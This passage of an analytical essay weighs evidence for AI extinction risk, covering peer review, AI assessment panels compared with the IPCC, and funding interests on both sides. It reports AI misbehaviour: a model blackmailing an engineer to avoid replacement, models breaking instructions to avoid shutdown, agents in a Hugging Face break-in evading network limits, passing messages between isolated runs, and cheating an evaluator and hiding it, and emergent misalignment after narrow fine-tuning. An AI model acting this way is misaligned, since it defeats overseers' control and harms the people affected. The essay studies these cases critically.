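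Another reply is that Cowen asked for something nobody could provide. In *Tyler Cowen’s challenge*, one contributor imagines someone ten million years ago trying to model the threat that chimpanzees' descendants would pose to ground sloths' descendants. The two animals lived on different continents, and a sloth could have crushed a chimpanzee. There was no trend to extrapolate, so anyone who saw the danger could only have told speculative stories about chimpanzees inventing weapons.

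This is a good answer to anyone who wants a model of an unprecedented event tested against data, a demand that is one of Diethelm and McKee's impossible expectations. But it is a weak reason to avoid journals. Philosophers regularly publish arguments without data, and economists often publish models mainly to show what follows from a set of assumptions. People worried about extinction could do the same, as Turner and Carlsmith partly did.

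Defenders can also say that AI researchers don't wait for journals. They publish mainly at peer-reviewed conferences, and they usually post their papers first on the preprint site arXiv. 404 Media notes that many major discoveries appear there before review is complete. Climate researchers who never publish in reviewed journals are unusual, so the lack of reviewed papers is evidence about their credibility. But good and bad AI papers both start out as preprints, so readers learn little about a new paper's quality from the fact that it is one. This argument works better for recent experiments than for an essay that its author never intends to submit anywhere.

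Forums do have critics. The replies to Cowen appeared on a forum, next to his challenge, and anyone could object to them. Criticism on a forum can be faster than journal review and far more open, but it works only if people are willing to speak. *Democratising Risk*, an account of what followed a paper criticising research on existential risk, says that many effective altruists thanked the paper's authors privately but would not have dared to write it themselves. Anonymous review would give such people some protection.

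Journals have not always been willing to test these arguments either. Thorstad says the most common reason leading journals reject his criticisms of effective altruism is that referees or editors think the positions he attacks are too poor to deserve a response. One editor turned down his paper on power-seeking theorems, describing some of the arguments it criticised as "silly napkin-math" and worrying that even a takedown might make them look legitimate. That editor's expert opinion is some evidence against the arguments. But if other editors reject criticism for the same reason, the arguments go untested in print, and outsiders can't treat the journals' silence as a refutation. Some criticism does get published, such as Thorstad's case against the idea that AI will rapidly improve itself far beyond human intelligence, which appeared in *Philosophical Studies* in 2024.

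The complaint about venues applies to sceptics too. LeCun and Huang have disputed Hinton's warnings in public remarks that no referee had to approve.

### What has now been through review

The publication record has changed since Cowen's challenge. In May 2024 *Science* published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, by Bengio, Hinton and 23 others, which warned that unchecked AI development could end with humanity marginalised or extinct. Its publication shows that the editors of a leading journal thought the danger worth discussing. But it is a policy article that reports no new experiments, so its publication doesn't show that anyone has verified the risk.

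Reviewers have also accepted experiments on how AI systems go wrong. Jan Betley and colleagues presented theirs at ICML, another leading conference, in 2025, and *Nature* published a version in January 2026. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, extra training on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that were not disclosed to the user. Afterwards, its answers to questions unrelated to code sometimes included harmful advice or claims that AI should enslave humans. About a fifth of its answers to a selected set of questions were of this kind, compared with none of the original model's.

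The comparisons in this experiment make it convincing. Training on secure code did not have the effect. Neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class, so the flaws alone can't explain the change. Referees could check whether these comparisons supported the conclusion that narrow training can have broad effects nobody intended. Hinton could cite this as evidence that developers do not fully control what their systems learn, and LeCun could cite it as another example of bad design.

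Much of the evidence about the newest models has not been peer reviewed. It comes from system cards, the reports on testing that companies publish when they release a model. In 2025, for example, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 described a test in which the model worked for a fictional company. The model learned from emails that an engineer was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. In one version of the test, the model tried to blackmail him in 84% of runs. Anthropic designed the test, ran it and decided what to publish. Outsiders can try similar tests on a released model, but they often cannot examine its training or the earlier versions that the company tested.

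Waiting for journals would not solve this, because a newer model would probably have replaced the model studied before the paper came out. *Nature* published Betley's experiment almost a year after the preprint appeared. A reader can still ask whether anyone outside the company has obtained the same result. Panels such as the one behind the International AI Safety Report, and a newer one at the United Nations, also have to decide how much weight to give evidence that no journal has reviewed.

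arXiv has meanwhile become stricter about arguments than about experiments. Since October 2025, under *Attention Authors* (2025), its computer science section has taken review articles and position papers, which argue for a view, only after a journal or conference has reviewed and accepted them. Moderators used to admit them at their own discretion. HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications* quotes arXiv's explanation that generative AI had made papers "fast and easy to write", especially those without new results. The Decoder adds that arXiv may extend the rule to other fields if they have the same problem.

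Under the rule, researchers can still post an unreviewed report of an experiment in which a model resists being switched off, but not an unreviewed paper arguing about what that result means for human survival. A position paper posted there under the new rule has therefore passed some review, but one from 2023 may not have. The rule could push more of the extinction debate back to the forums, where writers who fail review can still post.

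A few versions of the broader argument have passed peer review. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, by Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann, argues that systems trained by roughly today's methods could learn to pursue goals that conflict with human interests, and could undermine human control. It appeared in 2024 at ICLR, a conference that puts its referees' reports online, so outsiders can read the specialists' objections. Referees can judge whether such an argument is coherent and fits what researchers know about present systems, but they cannot check its prediction about much more capable ones.

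Most of the reasoning that leads from misbehaving models to human extinction is still in books, reports and forum posts. When someone says that peer-reviewed research supports concern about AI extinction, a reader should ask which step of that reasoning it supports. Betley's experiment is good evidence that training can go wrong in ways developers do not expect. It did not test whether a future system could defeat every attempt to stop it, so its publication in *Nature* does not make that claim more credible.

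## Scientific assessment bodies

Governments sometimes appoint a panel to review the research on a disputed question, because people outside the field don't have time to read it all. The panel, called an assessment body, reports what researchers agree on, what they dispute and what nobody knows. Its members weigh existing work rather than doing new research. For AI, that work includes preprints and company reports that no journal has reviewed. Two assessment bodies now cover AI, and people who worry about extinction cite both. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other.

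David Cash and colleagues (2003), in *Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development*, argued that scientific advice is likely to influence policy only if people find it credible, relevant and legitimate. Advice is credible if its evidence and arguments are sound, relevant if it answers questions that decision-makers face, and legitimate if the people who produced it treated opposing views and interests fairly. Improving one of these qualities can damage another. For example, letting governments comment on a draft may make it more legitimate to them but less credible to scientists.

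Credibility matters most to a reader who wants to know what is true. But legitimacy is also some evidence that a panel is right, because a panel that has listened to its opponents has had more chances to find its mistakes.

### How the IPCC works

Two UN agencies set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988, and 195 governments now belong to it. The governments agree on the outline of each report, nominate experts, and elect the bureau of scientists that picks the authors. Other specialists and then governments review the drafts, and the authors must answer every comment in writing. The 2021 report on the physical science had 234 authors, who cited over 14,000 works and answered about 78,000 comments.

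The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses fixed terms for how probable its conclusions are. "Likely" means a chance of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "extremely likely" at least 95%. It also states its confidence in a conclusion, based on how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. In 2001 the IPCC judged it likely that greenhouse gases had caused most of the previous 50 years' warming. It raised this to very likely in 2007, and in 2013 it called it extremely likely that human influence was the main cause. In 2021 it wrote that it was "unequivocal" that people had warmed the planet. Its later certainty is easier to believe because its earlier reports were more cautious.

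This vocabulary works less well for people who haven't learned it. David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por found in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009) that members of the public read such phrases as closer to even odds than the IPCC intended.

Under the IPCC's rules, authors should describe differing scientific views where they matter, and a government that cannot accept a passage can have its objection recorded. Authors can also withdraw, as the economist Richard Tol did in 2014 from the team drafting a summary on the effects of climate change. He thought the draft was alarmist.

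Governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line, with authors present to block changes that contradict the full report. This approval is the most criticised part of the process. In 2014 governments cut graphs of emissions by countries' income level from one summary, although the graphs stayed in the full report. Oweke adds in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Council on Foreign Relations) that approval has become harder as climate change has become more political, and that a full cycle of reports takes six or seven years.

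For an outsider, though, line-by-line approval by governments is some of the best evidence the IPCC offers. Saudi Arabia's officials have strong reasons to resist a sentence blaming fossil fuels for global warming, so if they approve one, the scientific case for it was probably too strong to reject. A finding that appears in the summary therefore deserves a lot of trust. The absence of a finding shows very little, because governments can also weaken or delete true warnings.

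### How the two AI bodies differ from it

The International AI Safety Report, which the UK government commissioned and Yoshua Bengio chairs, grew out of an AI summit that the government held in November 2023. About 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominate an advisory panel, but the writers decide what goes in and no government approves the text. The first full edition came out in January 2025, and an update followed that October. The second edition, published in February 2026, runs to 220 pages and draws on 100 experts, according to Transformer's interview *Yoshua Bengio*.

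The contributors do not all share Bengio's fears. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists Hinton and Stuart Russell among its writers and advisers, but also the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who argues that AI is a normal technology whose effects will take decades to spread. LeCun is not on the list. Advisers don't have to agree with every sentence, but Narayanan could at least object to any he thought were wrong.

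The UN body is newer and more formal. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February from more than 2,600 candidates. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that 117 countries voted for the appointments, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The United States objected to the UN's role, calling the panel an "overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The panel had not yet published any science to dispute. Ukraine supported the panel but worried that an expert nominated by Russia had a conflict of interest.

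The members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs. Judging by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members*, most of the others are computer scientists at universities, but they also include a philosopher, a children's rights specialist, and researchers at Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce.

The UN panel is meant to do for AI what the IPCC does for global warming, according to SpaceDaily, but governments have far less control over it. Oweke, who had negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, says that the bloc wanted governments to be able to give the panel some guidance and that richer countries fervently opposed this. The resolution they settled on was vague and did not set out how the panel should make decisions or handle conflicts of interest, so the co-chairs and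 their deputies have to write those rules. In the IPCC, all the member governments agree on such rules.

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) describes a trade-off between rigour, inclusiveness and speed. The panel's first report is at the fast extreme of that trade-off. The members first met in March 2026 and published the report on 1 July. Ressa told reporters that they wrote it in about a month and a half.

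### What they say about catastrophe

Both bodies have said less about catastrophe than people on either side tend to suggest. The table covers the two editions of the safety report, the UN panel's preliminary report and its September brief on the Hugging Face break-in.

| Publication | What the experts say | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Safety report, January 2025 | AI systems of the time could not escape human control for good; experts disagree widely about the next several years | How many experts hold each view |
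| Safety report, February 2026 | Systems still lack the necessary abilities but are improving at some of them, such as working autonomously | Whether and when they will acquire the rest |
| UN preliminary report, July 2026 | The gap between AI's abilities and methods of managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" | How likely this is, and whether it includes extinction |
| UN brief, September 2026 | Stopping the break-in "is no assurance that humans can reliably keep AI agents under control today" | The probability and timing of a severe loss of control |

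The International AI Safety Report 2025 is the most useful of these assessments on expert disagreement. According to the report, some experts thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest risk that deserved attention because the results would be so severe. Assessment bodies should describe the range of views like this when a field is split. But "some" could mean a handful of people or half the field, so readers still need surveys to learn how many experts hold each view.

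The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) is less clear. Its preliminary report follows the warning about catastrophic outcomes with an example of misuse, in which untrained people use AI for fraud, cyberattacks or biotechnology. The members discuss control only after that, writing, "There are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". This is true but weak evidence of danger, since nobody can guarantee that an aeroplane won't crash either. They have better evidence from laboratory tests, in which AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

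The panel also writes that the risk of losing control grows significantly as AI systems gain more autonomy, but it doesn't say how large the risk was before. An IPCC author would have had to use a term with a defined meaning. The panel does give figures for economic effects, with forecasts ranging from productivity gains of under 1% in ten years to a tenfold rise in output. It lists seven examples of areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including jobs, the environment and AI-assisted biological attacks. Loss of control is not among them, although the panel doesn't estimate its likelihood.

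At the launch, a reporter from the news agency AFP asked whether the panel should at least be able to warn governments that some path "could be the end of humanity". According to the United Nations transcript, Bengio answered that the panel keeps evidence apart from policy because truth gets distorted when it mixes with preferences, and he mentioned the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries. This is a good reason not to recommend laws, but it doesn't explain why the panel said nothing about the chance of extinction, which is a question of fact, however hard to answer. A simpler explanation is that 40 people could not have agreed on a number.

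The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's September brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, describes how the agents that broke into Hugging Face got round network restrictions, communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. No human directed the individual steps. In the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio says researchers had long named three conditions for losing control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. He says all three had now occurred together outside a laboratory.

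The panel's reading of the incident partly agrees with both camps, so quoting only one half misreports it. The panel says the immediate lesson is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity, which is close to what LeCun and Melanie Mitchell say. Its graver concern is that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do, which is close to what Hinton says.

The brief also defines loss of control broadly, as any case in which people can't reliably steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. This could include a program that runs out of control on one company's computers for a weekend as well as a machine that takes over the world. The statement in the press release that the key risk factors for loss of control came together therefore doesn't imply that the risk factors for extinction did. The panel says that the brief "does not predict severe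 loss of control", and adds that this uncertainty is no evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. The brief is also an advance, unedited version, and Oweke notes that the panel's briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports.

### Objections to the UN panel

A week after the preliminary report appeared, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) published the fullest criticism of it so far, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. They do not oppose such panels, and Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating this one.

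Tucker and colleagues first note that the panel names its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gives no amounts or conditions, and that it has published no declarations of its members' interests. They say this is not evidence that anyone has captured the panel. Other bodies do more. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, and the IPCC has a standing committee that reviews declarations in confidence. In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic.

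In its published answer, the panel says that its members serve in a personal capacity and have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. It also says that its secretariat, which a UN office coordinates, does not direct the science, and that the UN does not review or approve its findings. This largely settles Tucker and colleagues' question about whether governments filter the text, as they do at the IPCC. It does not settle the question about interests, because a member could refuse all instructions and still own shares in an AI company. The IPCC had no conflict-of-interest policy until 2011, 23 years after it was founded, but the new panel has less excuse because it can copy an existing policy.

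Their second complaint is that the panel smoothed over disagreement, although documenting disagreement is part of its mandate. Ressa sought to reassure people on this point by telling reporters that 40 scientists who have to agree move towards the centre, so the result was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling" and "the minimum we all agree on". But the report carries a disclaimer that "no member is expected to endorse every single point", so it cannot literally be that minimum. The disclaimer is ordinary for a group of this size, but readers can't tell whether all 40 members accept the passage on loss of control or whether ten of them think it overblown.

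Tucker and colleagues also point out that the panel criticises AI companies for designing their own safety tests, yet relies heavily on those companies, or on groups close to them, for evidence of what AI can do. The panel may have had little choice, because outsiders often have no access to the systems, and both co-chairs used the launch to call for more independent research. The panel had better evidence for the brief, which drew on an investigation by the evaluator METR and on disclosures from OpenAI, whose agents did the damage, and Hugging Face, which suffered it. The two companies had different reasons to slant their accounts, so the points on which they agree are fairly reliable.

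Their last main objection is that the panel put advanced AI and catastrophic risk first, covered the harms of existing systems less thoroughly, and never explained how it chose its priorities. They observe that these priorities match the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. The objection seems overstated for the preliminary report, which spends a few paragraphs on catastrophe and whole chapters on health, schools, jobs, neglected languages, elections and child safety. It fits the later brief better. In July the panel had named the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of regulation as likely subjects for its briefs, but the first one it published was about losing control of AI. The break-in was an obvious reason to change plans, but a published method for choosing subjects would have let outsiders check whether it was the actual reason.

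Tucker and colleagues want the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to publish such a method and its rules for handling minority views, and to use calibrated terms for uncertainty, as the IPCC does. The panel could do all of this before its next annual report, which will inform a UN meeting in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page.

### Can Bengio's panels make his view mainstream?

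Bengio, who leads both bodies, is one of the best-known people worried about extinction. He tries to keep his roles as chair and researcher separate. In the Transformer interview, for example, he gave his opinion on international treaties as a researcher. Few newspaper readers will notice the distinction, and a sceptic can fairly ask whether the two reports are just Bengio's opinion with official backing.

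The reports from the two bodies Bengio leads reflect more than his own views, because other people had to accept the text. Forty members broadly agreed to the UN report, including employees of companies that could lose money if governments took its warnings seriously. Bengio's colleagues also seem to have restrained him. He has signed a statement that compares the risk of extinction from AI to nuclear war, but neither body has said that extinction is likely.

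But that restraint also limits what the reports can prove. Most panels would accept a sentence as mild as "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" whether or not their members feared extinction, so it is almost no evidence either way about whether that fear is mainstream. The 2025 safety report is better evidence, and it shows that experts disagree.

The two bodies are also not independent of each other. Besides Bengio, at least three members of the UN panel (Bernhard Schölkopf, Teresa Ludermir and Balaraman Ravindran) are among the safety report's writers and advisers. The UN panel also cites the 2026 safety report for several of its main points, including the dilemma governments face if they wait for conclusive evidence. Some of their agreement is therefore the same people repeating themselves, which adds no evidence, as Goldman showed with his guru example.

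The biggest difference from the IPCC is that nobody with a strong reason to object has had to sign the AI assessments. Saudi Arabia approves the IPCC's summaries, whereas the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, voted against the UN panel's members before the panel had written anything. A co-chair who publicly doubts the danger would partly fill this gap. If LeCun had signed the passage on loss of control, it would be far more convincing to an undecided reader than it is with Bengio's signature.

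The two bodies are currently good evidence that loss of control is a respectable scientific subject, though some critics still deny this. They can't establish that most experts expect a catastrophe, and neither has claimed to.

### Whether such reports change minds

Nobody seems to have tested experimentally whether an endorsement from either AI body changes what the public thinks about extinction risk. The nearest evidence is on climate change, where van der Linden and colleagues raised people's estimates of agreement among climate scientists by telling them the true percentage. The AI bodies have no such figure, and the experiment did not test whether naming a panel adds to a figure's effect.

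Reporting disagreement may also weaken public support for action. In *Perceptions of Scientific Dissent Undermine Public Support for Environmental Policy*, Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen (2014) found in a US survey experiment that even modest dissent among scientists lowered support for environmental policy. If AI is similar, a UN panel that followed Tucker and colleagues' advice to publish its members' disagreements would give readers better evidence but probably persuade fewer of them. The panel should publish the disagreements anyway, because readers who later discovered a hidden split would have good reason to distrust everything else it had told them.

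## Money and vested interests

Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to publish its members' financial interests, but such a list only helps readers who know how to interpret it. Most people sense that they should believe a paid speaker less, but how much less depends on what she would have said if the facts had been different.

### How the discount works

Suppose a company's scientist and an independent scientist each assess a new chemical that is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. The independent scientist is right 90% of the time. The company's scientist, who could lose her job if she finds harm, calls the chemical safe 99% of the time when it is safe and 80% of the time when it is dangerous.

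| Who speaks | What she says | Chance she says it if it is true | Chance if it is false | Effect on the odds that it is true | Chance that it is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent scientist | Safe | 90% | 10% | × 9 | 90% |
| Company scientist | Safe | 99% | 80% | × 1.24 | 55% |
| Independent scientist | Dangerous | 90% | 10% | × 9 | 90% |
| Company scientist | Dangerous | 20% | 1% | × 20 | 95% |

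The company scientist's reassurance is almost no evidence of safety, because she would probably have given it whether or not it was true. Her warning is better evidence than the independent scientist's, because she has strong reasons not to give one and almost never gives one by mistake.

A scientist's pay can be a reason to discount her assurance that a chemical is safe, but it isn't evidence that the chemical is dangerous. If she would call any chemical safe, her assurance doesn't change the odds either way. Her pay also hardly matters if other laboratories repeat her experiments and get the same results.

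A reader also has to know whether a warning hurts or helps the speaker's employer. When a company's scientist warns about a chemical it makes, the scientist is not admitting something against the company's interest if it also sells a substitute. With AI companies, it is hard to tell which is the case. An Anthropic employee who says that AI could kill everyone may be admitting something that hurts the company, or may be advertising how powerful its product is.

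### What funding does to trust

People discount research that involves a company. In *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships*, Besley, McCright and colleagues (2017) told 526 Americans about a planned study of whether small amounts of trans fats in food are harmful. Each of the 15 versions named a different combination of four possible partners: Kellogg's, Purdue University, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group. Participants rated how fair the research would be on a seven-point scale, including whether the partners would hide unwelcome findings. A second experiment, with 627 people, described research on the possible benefits of genetically modified grain, with the Food and Drug Administration as the government partner.

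Including Kellogg's lowered the fairness rating by 0.92 points in the first experiment and 0.73 in the second. Including the campaigning group raised it by 0.41 and 0.27, while the university and the government agencies made no reliable difference. People who thought the research less fair were also less willing to use its results or pass them on. In a third experiment, 222 people described the trans-fat partnership's strengths and weaknesses in their own words. Of those whose version included Kellogg's, 77% wrote something negative, compared with 28% of the rest.

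Adding respectable partners repaired only part of the damage, as the average fairness ratings show.

| Partners | Trans fats | Modified grain |
|---|---|---|
| Kellogg's alone | 3.64 | 3.95 |
| Kellogg's, the university and the government agency | 4.23 | 3.95 |
| Kellogg's and all three others | 4.56 | 4.80 |
| The three others without Kellogg's | 5.29 | 5.03 |

Each version had only 26 to 50 readers, so small differences between rows could be due to chance. In later experiments, the same team replaced the partners with safeguards, such as an independent advisory board and a promise to publish all the data. A single safeguard helped only a little, and combining several added almost nothing.

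Where the work takes place also seems to matter. In *Understanding the impact of commercialization on public support for scientific research*, Critchley and Nicol report a telephone survey of 1,000 Australians about stem cell research. Support fell when the funding was private, and fell further when a private company did the research instead of a public university. Besley and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which disclosing industry funding made readers think less of the research and trust the researchers less. Larger financial ties lowered trust more, but patients did not become much less willing to join a clinical trial.

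The participants who read about Kellogg's were judging research that had no results yet. The arithmetic implies that the result should matter, because a study that Kellogg's helped run would be unusually convincing if it found that trans fats were harmful. People apparently do take the result into account. *Industry-Dominated Science Advisory Boards Are Perceived To Be Legitimate* (Árvai and colleagues, 2020) found that people accept such boards only when the boards recommend stricter rules.

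People are less suspicious of non-commercial interests. The Union of Concerned Scientists campaigns for causes, yet participants treated it as a check on bias. A British survey by CaSE (2026), which campaigns for science, found that 84% of people trust research charities to talk about research, 81% trust researchers and 38% trust journalists. One man said that scientists have a "producer interest" because the funding goes to them, but that he trusted them anyway. None of these studies tested AI, but if the same holds there, people will trust a charity that warns of extinction more than a company that gives the same warning, even if the charity's donors own shares in the company.

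### Who pays for the warnings

Some of those donors do own such shares. The largest funder of work on AI catastrophe is Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy. It mainly distributes the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Another funder is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped build Skype. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz also invested in it. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts the value of Anthropic and OpenAI in September 2026 at close to $1 trillion each.

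A researcher paid by a foundation that fears catastrophe would find it awkward to conclude that there is little to fear, so his warning deserves somewhat less weight. But foundations also choose people who were already worried, and he might hold the same opinion in another job without the grant. The money therefore matters most when people count how many experts agree, because ten institutes with one donor are much less independent than they look.

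The donors' interests are harder to judge. Tallinn gains if Anthropic prospers, but he also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which advocates a ban on superintelligence until it is safe. Such a ban would presumably cost Anthropic's shareholders a great deal, so protecting his investment seems an unlikely motive for promoting fear of AI.

Anthropic itself pays for political campaigning. It gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a nonprofit that promotes AI safeguards, and another $20 million in July. In announcing the first gift, Anthropic (2026) said one reason was that powerful systems can act against their users' intentions and outside their control. Neither gift may be spent on electing candidates, although each can free up other money for that purpose. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also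 gave $1 million of his own to the related network of super PACs. These are American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) reports that employees can give up to $5,000 a year each to a separate committee.

Public First Action had raised over $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had supplied about a quarter of that. The group does not have to name its other donors because of the type of nonprofit it is.

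### Who pays for the reassurance

People who dismiss the danger often have a more direct stake. Any serious limit on training AI systems would reduce chip sales at Nvidia, Huang's company. LeCun has long argued that the current kind of chatbot is a dead end, and his new company is working on an alternative, so he would gain if investors believed that his rivals' systems are too limited to be very useful or very dangerous. Thousands of engineers at AI companies, including many who are worried about the danger, hold shares that strict regulation could make less valuable.

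The industry's main political group is Leading the Future, a super PAC that wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), filed with the Federal Election Commission, lists $50.3 million in receipts between August and December 2025. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz gave $25 million, which the filing divides equally between its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each. Andreessen and Horowitz had each doubled their share by the end of March 2026, which brought the total to $75.5 million, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). Those four people had given $75 million of it.

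The filings don't show all the money raised. In April, the group said that it and its affiliates had raised over $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). One affiliate, Build American AI, campaigns against stricter regulation and doesn't have to disclose its donors, according to Citation Needed, a site that tracks technology companies' political spending. Outsiders therefore can't tell who gave the money missing from the filings, or how much of it donors had only promised.

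AI super PACs on both sides spent $79 million across 68 seats in the 2026 midterm elections, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The most expensive race was a New York primary, where Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to another candidate who had also campaigned on AI safety. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that by October, Brockman had told his staff he did not plan to give a second $25 million.

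This money shows that very rich people would benefit if voters thought the danger was exaggerated. None of it is payment for saying that extinction is impossible, though. Leading the Future campaigns about AI rules, and someone could fear extinction and still prefer national rules to state ones.

### Do the interests cancel out?

Money still matters when both camps have something to gain, because their interests cancel out only if both would have been equally ready to say what they said regardless of the facts. In the invented example, a paid reassurance multiplies the odds of safety by 1.24, and a warning from an equally interested speaker on the other side returns the odds to even. The reader has then learned nothing from either speaker, and has no reason to conclude that the truth lies halfway between them.

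It is hard to know how much money sways people's views on AI risk. There is far more money in building AI than in warning about it, but how much money a person has is a poor measure of how much it affects their judgement. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, would be rich whatever happened to AI regulation, while a researcher at a small charity may depend on one donor for their whole income.

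A better approach is to see what people with less at stake think. Stuart Russell and Bengio, both professors, warn of extinction, though Bengio has some stake because he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that has taken money from Tallinn and Open Philanthropy. Melanie Mitchell and the linguist Emily Bender, also academics, think the warnings are badly misconceived. The disagreement persists among people employed by neither AI companies nor safety foundations, which suggests that money is not its main cause, although money may well affect how much attention each side gets.

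### Fear as a way to win favourable rules

Critics accuse the companies that warn about AI of profiting from fear. One version of this charge is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. Testing and security cost a large company little relative to its income, but they could ruin a start-up. In *AI Risks*, published on Schneier on Security in 2023, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argued that the regulations Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta were proposing would probably preserve the leading companies' position.

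In *Anthropic is donating another $20 million to Public First Action* (2026), Anthropic calls for tighter export controls on advanced chips and a crackdown on distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Both would hurt its Chinese competitors. The company also calls for compulsory testing, independent evaluation and strong security at frontier developers, and wants governments to be able to slow or block the release of dangerous models. That power would fall first on companies with the most advanced models, including Anthropic.

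The charge fits OpenAI less well. Its chief executive asked for regulation in 2023, but its president later gave millions to a group that wants less of it. Schneier and Sanders themselves point out that while Europe was drafting its AI law, large American companies lobbied to exempt their general-purpose systems from the tightest rules. This looks like ordinary self-interest. A company that welcomes regulation in principle and resists it when it is about to apply has no particular need to frighten anyone.

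Even if the charge is true, it is a reason to examine the proposed rules, not to think AI is safe. Fire is a real danger even though companies that make fire doors profit from strict building codes.

### Fear as marketing

The other version of the charge is that frightening stories sell AI. O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, argues that apocalyptic ideas feed the hype about AI and help the industry attract investment. The reasoning is that a machine that might be able to destroy civilisation must also be capable of ordinary business tasks, such as keeping a company's accounts.

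Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) discusses a story in OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, in which the model got a human worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep bots out. The card leaves out the testers' prompts and interventions, so the model seems more independent than it was. Companies publish these cards voluntarily, and the article suggests that they make their products sound frightening because no advertising could promote them better.

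In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball argues that the industry has set the terms of debate by drawing on a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines and by cultivating the idea that its founders are geniuses whose work nobody else can understand. The danger of AI then serves as proof of their genius. He adds that the industry has been so successful that it now seems to believe its own myth, so his argument doesn't depend on anyone lying. In his other essay, Ball cites the science policy scholar Jack Stilgoe, who says that talk of extinction may hide more immediate harms whether or not anyone intends it to.

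But the history doesn't support the claim that the industry imposed the story. Ball himself mentions Bostrom's 2014 book and Stephen Hawking's warnings, and neither man was selling AI. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody should build superintelligence, which a company trying to build it would be unlikely to use as marketing. It is also hard to explain as marketing the warnings of people who gave up jobs or risked money to speak. Hinton gave up his job at Google. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the condition, so he kept them. In the table's terms, his was a warning from a company scientist who expected to lose by it.

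The charge works better as an explanation of why warnings spread. Companies can repeat the frightening claims that suit them, and journalists will print them. TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* said in 2023 that the people who warn may be sincere while others exploit them. If so, readers will hear about extinction more often than the evidence alone would justify, but the repetition makes the original argument neither stronger nor weaker.

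It isn't clear that fear helps the AI companies. In Sledge's report, Rick Claypool of the campaign group Public Citizen says the companies underestimated how much people dislike data centres and AI systems that their makers say will "automate jobs and maybe kill us all". The same warning could raise a company's share price with investors but hurt it with voters in an election. Until someone measures both effects, a warning from an AI company is probably weaker evidence than a true admission against interest but stronger than an advertisement.

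### Why the believers keep building

So many people who fear AI still work on it, which is puzzling if their fear is sincere. *Current Affairs* made this complaint in the headline *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*. Hubinger, for example, works at Anthropic despite his own estimate of the risk.

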